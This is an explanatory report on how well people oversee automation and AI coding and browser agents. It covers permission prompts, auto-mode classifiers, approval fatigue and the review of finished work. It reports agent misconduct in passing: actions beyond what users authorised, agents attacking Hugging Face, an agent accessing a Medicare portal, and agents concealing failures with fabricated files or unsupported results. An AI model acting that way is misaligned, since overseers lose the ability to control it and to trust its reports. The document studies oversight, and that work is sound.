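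Johnson found that automation worked best when it responded to the operator's state, such as signs of high workload, and least consistently when it responded to poor performance. Some operators found performance triggers stressful because they worried that the machine would take over when they faltered. A performance trigger did work in the 1996 experiment, but that trigger gave work to the person, and only once. Every switch can also cause confusion about who is in control, and someone who thinks the automation still has the task may not act.

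Periods of manual work should also preserve skill, but few studies have tested this. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists maintaining skills among the benefits of adaptive automation and cites seven studies for the whole list. Two of those studies are the 1996 and 2004 experiments just described. The first lasted 90 minutes, and the second measured performance, awareness and workload, so neither can show that people keep their skills over months. None of Johnson's 35 studies measured long-term retention. Two of them tested people's manual performance afterwards. One found no significant difference, and the other suggested a slight decline.

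### Training with failures

People who have seen automation fail behave differently from people who have only heard that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to supervise the life support system of a simulated spacecraft. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenters told these students afterwards how many faults they had detected.

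The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly and failed to report the tenth. Eight of the ten students who had only received the warning missed that fault (80%), compared with two of the eleven who had experienced such failures (18%). With so few students, the size of the effect is uncertain, but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.01, one-tailed).

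When the aid missed another fault, similar shares of the two groups overlooked it (22% and 18%). The first group had apparently learned from one failure on the job what the others had learned in training. Training with failures is still worthwhile because it lets people make that first mistake in a simulator.

However, learning to look for missing alarms did not teach students to doubt the aid's diagnoses. At the end, the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, in almost equal proportions in both groups. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missing alarms.

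Failure to check doesn't explain all the wrong repairs. Students who rejected the false diagnosis had previously checked an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Training this last group to check more would not have helped, because they needed to understand what the readings meant.

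These results refine the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. Practice gives people a reason to check the automation only if it sometimes fails while they practise. But a training programme would need examples of every important way the automation can fail. The students also took the test on the same day they trained with the aid, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would need a refresher.

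### Test faults in live work

Another measure is to insert artificial failures into supervisors' ordinary work. Airports do this at baggage checkpoints with threat image projection, software that adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag. The screener then learns that the image was a test.

Test faults might work because they make faults more common, and the ideal observer caught only 10% of faults when 1% of cases were faulty. The table keeps the same sensitivity of 2 and assumes that the supervisor can't tell tests from real faults, knows their combined rate, and considers a missed test, a missed real fault and a false alarm equally bad.

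| Test faults added to 10,000 real cases | Share of all cases that are faulty | Real faults caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 sound cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 5 |
| About 100 | 2% | 17 | 16 |
| About 420 | 5% | 32 | about 70 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 46 | about 180 |
| About 2,400 | 20% | 62 | about 450 |

Adding 1,000 tests has the same effect on the supervisor's threshold as making a missed real fault 11 times as bad. The tests are useful when the supervisor has little personal reason to fear a miss, as with a screener who may never find out about a missed bomb part but will hear about a missed test within a minute.

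In the model, the tests don't make supervisors better at telling a faulty case from a sound one. Supervisors catch more real faults only because they raise more alarms. At the 1,000-test level, they raise nearly five extra false alarms for each additional fault they catch. Real supervisors might gain more than this, because feedback on known faults could teach them what to look for. They could gain less if the tests have a recognisable style, because they would then learn to spot the tests.

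With 1,000 test faults and 100 real ones, ten out of every eleven faults a supervisor sees are tests. A supervisor who realises this may respond to a real fault without much urgency. Tests can also add work. If they raise a reviewer's load by 10%, from 25 requests an hour to 27.5, the average time to an answer in the queue described earlier doubles from 12 minutes to 24.

Still, an organisation can use tests to measure how well its supervisors are doing. It can rarely do this with real faults, because nobody counts the ones that everyone missed. If a supervisor catches 46 out of 100 tests, the true rate is probably between about 36% and 56%. This estimate is rough, but far better than inferring vigilance from a year without accidents.

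### Showing what the automation is doing

Transparency means showing people what the automation is doing and why. A display may show the planned action, the reasons for it, and the predicted result. For the airliner with a storm ahead, these could be a left turn, the position of the storm, and an arrival six minutes late with enough fuel in reserve. Wickens also counts a clear display of the raw data the automation uses as transparency.

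Bhaskara, in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, describes the aim of agent transparency as improving both trust and appropriate reliance. These can conflict, because an explanation that makes people trust wrong advice makes their reliance less appropriate. Experiments on transparency therefore need to include occasions when the machine is wrong.

Reviews and meta-analyses generally associate transparency with more accurate use of automation, without longer decision times or higher workload. Results for a ship collision-avoidance system are similar. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation built on several studies, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. But using advice accurately is only part of recovering from a failure, because a supervisor can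 reject a bad recommendation and still not know what to do instead.

Reducing the degree of automation makes failures less harmful but gives up some of its benefits. Wickens makes the bolder suggestion that a transparent display might reduce the harm and keep the benefits, which he calls a "free lunch". He supports this with combined results from two experiments on air traffic control, in which 48 people with previous experience used an aid that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of correct advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have put the aircraft in conflict with another. Half the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft from the side, so they could see altitudes as well as map positions.

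Participants with the display did slightly better when the advice was right and much better at the first failure. They also answered more questions about the traffic correctly.

It is less certain that the display removed the penalty of high automation. Each group had at most 24 people, so a success rate at the first failure could be off by as much as 20 percentage points. Wickens also acknowledges that the experiments didn't include a failure of a less automated aid, and says the full experiment remains to be done. Without that comparison, the experiments can't rule out that the display helped everyone, whatever the degree of automation. The display showed participants the altitudes they needed to check the aid's advice, rather than how the aid had arrived at it. The result therefore supports giving supervisors better evidence, but it doesn't show that a written justification from the machine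 would work as well.

Better evidence can help supervisors catch many more faults. If a display raised the ideal observer's sensitivity from 2 to 3, with faults still at 1% and misses and false alarms equally bad, the catch rate would rise from 10% to 49%. Adding 1,000 test faults would give a slightly lower catch rate and about 180 false alarms, compared with about 12 for the better display. A display that only made the machine's conclusions more persuasive would not raise sensitivity.

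### Rest and rotation

The evidence for short watches is mostly indirect. Mackworth's observers caught about 85% of signals in the first half hour but only 77 or 78% over the full two hours. Bringing in a fresh observer every half hour might raise overall detection by seven or eight percentage points, but it would require considerably more staff. Rest would help less if people miss failures because they have learned to rely on the automation. In the 1996 experiment, detection was still low ten minutes into the second session, so starting a new session had apparently not restored it.

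After each rotation, the new person also has to catch up. If that took the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's operators allowed, people on half-hour turns would spend at least half as long catching up as watching. Frequent rotation therefore suits baggage screening, where screeners can judge each bag by itself, better than it suits a process whose current state depends on what happened an hour ago.

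### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on why interventions fail. The table separates what the experiments found from what seems likely on other grounds.

| Remedy | Intervention time | Detection of failures | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving part of the task with the person | Probably shorter, if the person stays aware of the situation | Fewer collisions after a wrong path in the robotic arm study | Practice only in the part that remains |
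| Handing the task back | Little direct evidence | Better after ten minutes of manual work | Plausible benefit, hardly tested |
| Training with failures | Probably shorter for familiar failures | Better for the kind of failure practised | Practice in diagnosis and recovery |
| Test faults | Little reason to expect a change | Should rise, with more false alarms | Practice in recognition, not recovery |
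| Transparency | Could shorten diagnosis | Better response to wrong advice when the display shows the relevant evidence | No practice in manual control |
| Rest and rotation | Longer just after a handover | Probably a modest gain | No direct benefit |

Regular manual practice is the most obvious way to maintain skill, though the evidence for it is thin. Practice should cover reasoning as well as handling the controls, because the pilots in Casner's study had more trouble keeping track of where they were than steering. Transparency and failure training look more promising for supervisors who notice problems but take too long to understand them.

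None of these measures helps much if the time budget is shorter than a human response. In the earlier veto example, only 16% of supervisors who noticed a fault could object within 5 seconds. Suppose training and a better display cut the median intervention time from 9 seconds to 6, with the same relative spread, and raised the chance of noticing to 90%. Supervisors would then stop 34% of harmful actions within a 5-second window, but only 3% within a 2-second one. When the window is that short, protection has to come from an automatic stop, an enforced delay or a limit set beforehand.

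## How people supervise AI agents, as measured so far

Test faults can also show how well people supervise AI agents. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, ran an experiment in which one permission prompt was for a dangerous action.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes coding sessions by 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

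Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model called a classifier reviews each action instead of a person and allows or blocks it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

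| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. If a tester and the classifier had both reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone.

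Testers also did worse late in a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. They had also seen 50 harmless prompts, and even an alert observer catches fewer faults after learning that faults are rare.

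With over a thousand testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. A bigger problem is that the testers had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. Programmers protecting their own database have more reason to act on a weak suspicion, so they might do much better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product. Its post doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment either, even though a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

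An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. But it also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and both posts advise people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

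Anthropic's data from real sessions show a difference in the same direction as the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the result depends on which sessions the systems flagged. If the systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode would look safer than it is.

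The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how programmers perform on their own projects. But the experiment does show that most people can approve a clearly dangerous command when prompted to check it.

### What approval rates leave out

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Anthropic suspects that many people approve by reflex, but the approval rate alone doesn't show this.

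Suppose that one of 1,000 commands sent for approval is harmful. A perfect reviewer would refuse only that one, for an approval rate of 99.9%. A reviewer who refuses it along with 29 harmless commands that she would rather do differently has an approval rate of 97%. So does a reviewer who refuses 30 harmless commands and approves the harmful one.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is evidence against general carelessness. But a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a single command does, and they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. The difference between 39% for plans and 3% for commands therefore doesn't show that users read commands less carefully than they should.

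Users' settings show that many have decided permission prompts aren't worth the interruption, at least for some of their work. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

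They may be right about many of the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and counts user review as a factor in 105. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt to run a Python script called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. These reports can't show how often prompts prevent harm, because people seldom report problems that were prevented.

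According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Approval fatigue means that people get used to the prompts and stop examining them. It could plausibly explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but in other experiments people also approved harmful actions after only a few prompts.

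### Approving harmful actions when they are common

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each. Half the actions were harmful, so rarity can't explain the volunteers' mistakes, and 12 decisions are too few to cause much fatigue.

In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then requests permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. To see why the action is forbidden, the reviewer has to know the user's original instruction and how the agent made the file.

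Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful actions approved | Sound actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

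Part of the improvement came from reviewers refusing more actions of every kind, but they also got better at telling harmful actions from sound ones. Their pooled results convert to a sensitivity (d') of about 1.3 with the short description and 1.8 with the fullest display. If only 1% of actions were harmful and a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, an ideal observer with those sensitivities would catch 12% of harmful actions with the short description and 34% with the fullest display. Reviewers also took twice as long, so each could supervise only about half as many agents.

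The last two displays contained the same facts, but only one stated their combined effect. Users did better with that one, though Hossain and colleagues can't rule out that stating the effect made no difference. Each display had only 20 users, all unpaid, and the analysis was exploratory. Better information probably helps, but even with the best display, users let through a quarter of the harmful actions.

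People may also approve an action that goes beyond their request because they like it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a personal assistant through a scripted day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

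Nearly 90% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested action few would mind, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the airport call, they approved about a third of the unrequested actions. That figure still includes cheap travel insurance, which some people may have wanted.

Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts. In one group, a model let some actions through and left about ten decisions to each participant, including all seven unrequested actions. This group approved 46% of those seven actions, slightly more than the 40% among people who answered all 18 prompts. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" 81% of the time and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

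If approval fatigue were the main cause, the groups with fewer prompts should have done better. Perhaps 18 prompts are too few to cause it, or people who had written "ask" into a rule felt they had already been careful. The experiment can't show whether either explanation is right, and the third group wasn't fully comparable because later recruits all went into it. But it does show that people who are asked less often don't necessarily examine each request more closely.

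### From approval to interruption

Experienced users are more likely to let an agent run without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

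The change amounts to a move from management by consent to management by exception. Someone who reviews each action can object by refusing a prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt. Once the prompts are off, the only way to object while the agent works is to interrupt it. Experienced users' higher interruption rate may therefore reflect a different way of objecting and doesn't show that they object more often overall.

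The figures also don't follow a typical user over time. They cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, or given it different work.

Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is reasonable because people have to notice something before they interrupt. But few of the reasons it lists concern danger. In 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither the interruption rate nor the approval rate measures how many failures went unnoticed.

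Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so users often have little time to follow the work and object. The longest turns require users to stay attentive. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns increased from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. One of 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. That user could stop the agent at any time but was out of the loop in practice.

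Researchers know less about how well people oversee an agent that proceeds unless they object. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did eight tasks alone and oversaw an agent on eight others. The sample websites contained dark patterns, designs that manipulate users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. While overseeing, participants signalled approval by letting the playback continue. According to Hossain and colleagues, research by Tang and colleagues shows that overseeing this kind of agent helps people avoid manipulative designs, but also narrows their attention and adds to their mental load.

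Product defaults now encourage the move away from consent. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most other Claude apps. In this mode, the classifier reviews the agent's actions, and manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Cursor, another maker of coding software, says only about 7% of chats in its similar mode interrupt the user at all. A person who supervises this way is on the loop at most, and must do much of their checking after the agent has finished.

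### Checking finished work

People often miss errors at that stage too. In the main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

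Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was about as high when they had found the defect, so a supervisor's confidence is a poor guide to whether the work is correct. They spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of that time must have gone into the repair.

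Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than infrequent users. This weakens the idea that experienced users can safely approve fewer actions manually because they have learned when to step in. But the experiment had 36 participants, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from frequent use.

In two other tasks the checks failed visibly, and participants readily identified the problem. Seeing these failures did not make them more careful for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Participants also did better in the second half of the experiment, after they had seen how their first three solutions had actually performed. This fits the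 earlier finding that people check automation more closely after experiencing its failures, though practice could explain some of the improvement.

A better display can help people find errors faster without helping them find more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, partly by researchers at Microsoft, of how people check an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology firm gave the agent several tasks at once. On one task, working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

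Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it. Their accuracy hardly changed, though the sample was too small to rule out a useful gain. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants in these studies often accepted a wrong answer because the agent had followed a reasonable process, which suggests that a tidy account of the steps can distract people from a mistake in one of them.

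### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

In most work, no experimenter has planted a known defect, so someone has to decide what counts as an error. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study for the research institute Data & Society, describe how scientists at a computational biology laboratory do this while testing whether coding agents can do ordinary research tasks in a scientifically acceptable way. Passi and Singh use examples from the laboratory to illustrate auditing finished work, monitoring work in progress and steering an agent before it starts.

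In the auditing example, the agent had to use recordings of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group. The agent's figures fell within the accepted range, so the output passed. When the team checked its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the average.

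Checking the result would never have exposed the error, which could have produced badly wrong figures with other flies. But checking the process takes time. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading the 7,230-word log would take half an hour at 240 words a minute.

The lead researcher relied on a quick visual check to monitor the agent. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a graph of their positions should show one line rising as the other falls. If it doesn't, something went wrong before the agent began to classify the movements. An expert can see this in seconds without reading the agent's code.

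The same check can miss a smaller error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks plausible. The laboratory doesn't watch its agents continuously, so the example shows what a person might usefully monitor, but not how reliably anyone would catch a problem while an agent was running.

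Scientists steering the agent had to decide how much to tell it in advance. In a small trial, it did slightly worse with a short prompt, which left it to choose more of the method, than with a detailed one. The detailed prompt left less room for error, but it cost more to run and required the scientists to work out much of the method first. Users who have to specify every step lose much of the benefit of delegating.

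The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also set limits for agents beforehand and plan with them. One used a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems, because developers "never know" for certain what an agent will do. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) set limits in advance, watch the agent work and review its work afterward. How closely they supervise depends on the risk, their trust in the agent and the time they have.

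None of this fieldwork gives error rates. The biologists were also testing the agents, so they had more reason to look for mistakes than someone who just needs an answer. But their examples suggest that supervisors need enough expertise to know which step could go wrong and what a failure would look like.

### How long harmful actions go unnoticed

In two incidents in 2026, the delays were far longer than the seconds and minutes in these experiments. Agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, so it knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents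 were responsible.

In the other incident, an agent accessed a portal for Medicare, part of the US public health insurance system, in June. The agent's developer learned of this in August, one to three months later.

Both delays came mostly from the first step of an intervention, noticing that something is wrong, so a faster stop button would not have shortened them. Two cases can't show how long discovery usually takes. Even a complete list of known incidents would probably understate the usual time, because it would leave out incidents not yet discovered.

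## Which findings carry over to AI agents and which do not

Research on pilots, drivers and plant operators suggests how well people will oversee AI agents, but few researchers have directly tested whether its findings apply to that work. Five of the findings lead to predictions specific enough to test.

| Prediction for overseers of agents | Earlier finding | Reason | Result that would refute it |
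|---|---|---|---|
| They catch a smaller share of harmful actions when such actions are rarer | In the 1992 flight simulation, detection improved once participants had more malfunctions to catch | When faults are rare, people sensibly want stronger evidence before they object | The catch rate stays the same when the harmful share falls from 10% to 1% |
| They review each prompt less carefully when prompts are more frequent | Operators of simulated combat aircraft began to accept plans automatically | Everyone notices a delay, while an unread approval usually does no harm | Reading time and catch rate hold steady as prompts per hour rise and the harmful share stays fixed |
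| They need longer to judge work they did not follow | In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people with low situation awareness decided more slowly after a failure | They have to reconstruct what happened and why | People who return at the end judge the work as quickly and accurately as people who followed it |
| They cannot veto actions that finish within their intervention time | Knight's program made nearly 1,500 trades a second while staff looked for the fault | The action is complete before the objection takes effect | Overseers regularly stop actions that finish faster than their measured intervention times |
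| They get worse at checking when agents do the work | Pilots who stopped flying for four months forgot procedures and lost track of their position | Judging work draws on knowledge that people maintain by doing it | After a year, overseers find as many planted faults as colleagues who kept working by hand |

### Testing the predictions

The effect of rarity is the easiest to test, because an organisation can plant fake harmful actions among an agent's real actions. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an ideal observer with a sensitivity of 2 catches 85% of harmful commands when they make up 10% of the total, but only 44% when they make up 1%. If 100 programmers each reviewed 100 commands at the 1% rate, they would see 100 harmful commands between them, enough to tell 44% from 85%.

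Existing experiments are consistent with the prediction that overseers refuse a smaller share of harmful actions when such actions are rare. Volunteers refused between 45% and 76% of harmful actions when half of all actions were harmful, while Anthropic's testers refused 14% when a session contained only one dangerous prompt. The experiments also differed in their participants, actions and displays, so rarity may explain only part of the gap.

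The effects of rarity and frequency are easy to confuse, because removing harmless prompts makes harmful ones less rare and all prompts less frequent. In Yan's experiment, a filter removed nearly half the prompts, which raised the share that were for unrequested actions from 39% to about 70%. Under both predictions, people should have blocked more of the unrequested actions. They blocked slightly fewer, but this is weak evidence against the predictions because there were so few prompts.

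Companies could also look for shallow review in their own records. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay constant, or whether reviews take no longer when an agent's work gets more complex. Either pattern could mean reviewers have stopped paying attention, but faster reviews could also come from practice. Planted faults would help distinguish these two explanations.

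Interviews provide some evidence that unfamiliar work takes longer to judge. Several of the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found agents' code harder to review than their own, and one spent quite a while on a change as small as a font size.

Even if this prediction is right, following an agent's work may not be worth the time. Someone who ignores an agent for 30 minutes and then needs ten extra minutes to judge the result still saves 20 minutes. Following along is worthwhile if it prevents harm during those 30 minutes or makes the final judgement more accurate. But people who checked web agents often accepted a wrong answer because the process had looked reasonable, so following along could also make that judgement less accurate.

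The prediction about vetoes is mostly arithmetic. If the median intervention time is 9 seconds, as assumed earlier, fewer than one in 100 overseers who noticed a problem would stop an action that took 2 seconds. More could stop it if they anticipated it. For example, if step four of an agent's plan is to clear some old database tables, the overseer can object during step two. A fair test of the prediction would therefore use actions that overseers can't anticipate from the plan or the earlier steps.

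The loss of checking skill is the hardest effect to predict. Pilots who supervise an autopilot get little practice flying by hand, but programmers who review agents' code get a lot of practice reading code. Their ability to write code could fade while their ability to check it holds up or even improves. Researchers would have to test checking separately from writing, and test the same people more than once.

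### Where agents are easier to oversee

Stopping an AI agent is usually safe, whereas a pilot can't halt an aircraft in mid-air. A programmer can pause most coding agents for an hour and find the files as the agent left them. She has to stop the agent in time, but she can then take as long as she likes to understand what went wrong. Much of the research on take-over times is about people who had to act and understand the problem within seconds.

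There are exceptions. Pausing an agent halfway through moving a database could leave some records in the old place and some in the new one. If the agent is defending a network against an attack, pausing it helps the attacker.

People can also undo some of what agents do. Version control, which is software that stores earlier states of a project's files, can restore deleted code in seconds, but nobody can recall an e-mail that the recipient has read. Undoing an action also requires someone to discover the harm in time:

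share of harmful actions that do lasting damage = share not stopped × (1 − share reversible × share of those discovered in time)

Suppose an overseer stops 40% of harmful actions, 75% of the rest are reversible, and someone discovers 60% of those in time to undo them. Then 33% of harmful actions do lasting damage, compared with 60% if nobody could undo anything. If people discover only 20% in time, lasting damage rises to 51%. Backups are therefore much less useful when people rarely check the finished work.

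Finally, the overseer often doesn't have to take over the task. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that an agent that had gone astray rarely recovered when given better information, and that stopping it, rewriting the prompt and starting again worked better. The lumberjack dispute over recovery from failures matters less if people can give the job to a fresh agent. It still matters for jobs that agents repeatedly fail at, and for organisations that suddenly lose access to their agents.

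### Where agents are harder to oversee

A driver who looks up can see a stationary lorry at a glance, but an overseer judging a change to a payment program may have to read several files and work out how they interact. The interviewed developers felt they had to review all the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. If each review takes 15 minutes and the agent needs two corrections, the three reviews take 45 minutes.

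An agent may fail without triggering an alarm. The developers relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, and one said that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent starts doing things nobody asked for. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so newer agents may stay on task for longer. Either way, watching for long runs does not help an overseer spot a wrong calculation that the agent delivers on time.

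The agent may also know more about the task than the overseer, a problem Bainbridge raised that now comes up in ordinary programming. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who relies too much on an agent in an unfamiliar programming language. The developer can tell whether the program runs but may not know the language's typical security mistakes.

An agent's account of its own work may also be wrong. Unlike a faulty altimeter, which only gives a wrong number, a faulty agent may give a wrong result with a fluent explanation of why it is right. One developer estimated that agents are wrong about their own reasons 10% of the time, and very confident about it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files or reporting unsupported results. Overseers therefore need some evidence that the agent did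 not write, such as an automatic log of its commands.

### Endsley's ironies of AI

Mica Endsley, who ran the 1995 experiment with Kiris on lost awareness, extended Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). Her first irony is that AI is still not very intelligent. The other four are that, as AI improves, people understand it less, compensate less well for its shortcomings, find it harder to recognise its limits and biases, and, as it communicates more naturally, find it harder to judge how far to trust it.

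Endsley's claim that AI is unintelligent has held up least well. Endsley wrote within months of ChatGPT's release and described it as able only to rephrase stored information and predict the next word, which is a poor description of agents that write and test software. The other ironies don't depend on this claim, and most should get worse as AI becomes more capable.

She argues that people come to understand what a system can do mainly by using it, so their knowledge goes out of date when the system changes. A pilot may use the same type of autopilot for years, but a programmer who has learned where one model tends to fail may be working with a different one next month, without knowing which lessons still apply.

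The argument about compensation has more evidence. People who realise they have lost track of a situation tend to act cautiously and look for more information, but often they don't realise it. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites Endsley's own meta-analysis of 37 studies, which found a very poor correlation between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were. It also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness and 45% said it made them more complacent. Confidence was a similarly poor guide for Dissanayake's programmers.

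The last irony is partly about presentation. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley says that people struggle to judge an otherwise well-functioning language model because they don't know its sources or whether it has mixed errors with correct facts. The same problem applies to an agent's report on its work, but she offers no measurements of people overseeing agents. Her evidence comes mainly from earlier automation and from people who use AI for advice.

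### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Endsley and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight requires situation awareness, critical judgement and knowledge of the task. People who use AI for long periods exercise these abilities less, so they become worse at catching its mistakes. They then approve more work without examining it properly and get even less practice.

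Mitchell and colleagues add that training could reinforce the problem. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback. If tired reviewers approve any plan with a confident, readable summary, and the developer counts each approval as a success, training would favour confident summaries over plans that reviewers can check. This happens whenever approval is easier to obtain than correct work, even if nobody intends it. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and don't report that anyone has observed all of it.

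Much of their evidence for declining ability concerns AI users in general, not overseers of agents. They cite a study of endoscopists who may have lost skill after using AI in colonoscopies. This is relevant because spotting an abnormality is a kind of checking. But the doctors were doing the examinations themselves, and because the study was observational, other changes could have caused the decline. They also cite an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The essay writers were not checking an agent's work, and lower connectivity may only mean that their task was easier.

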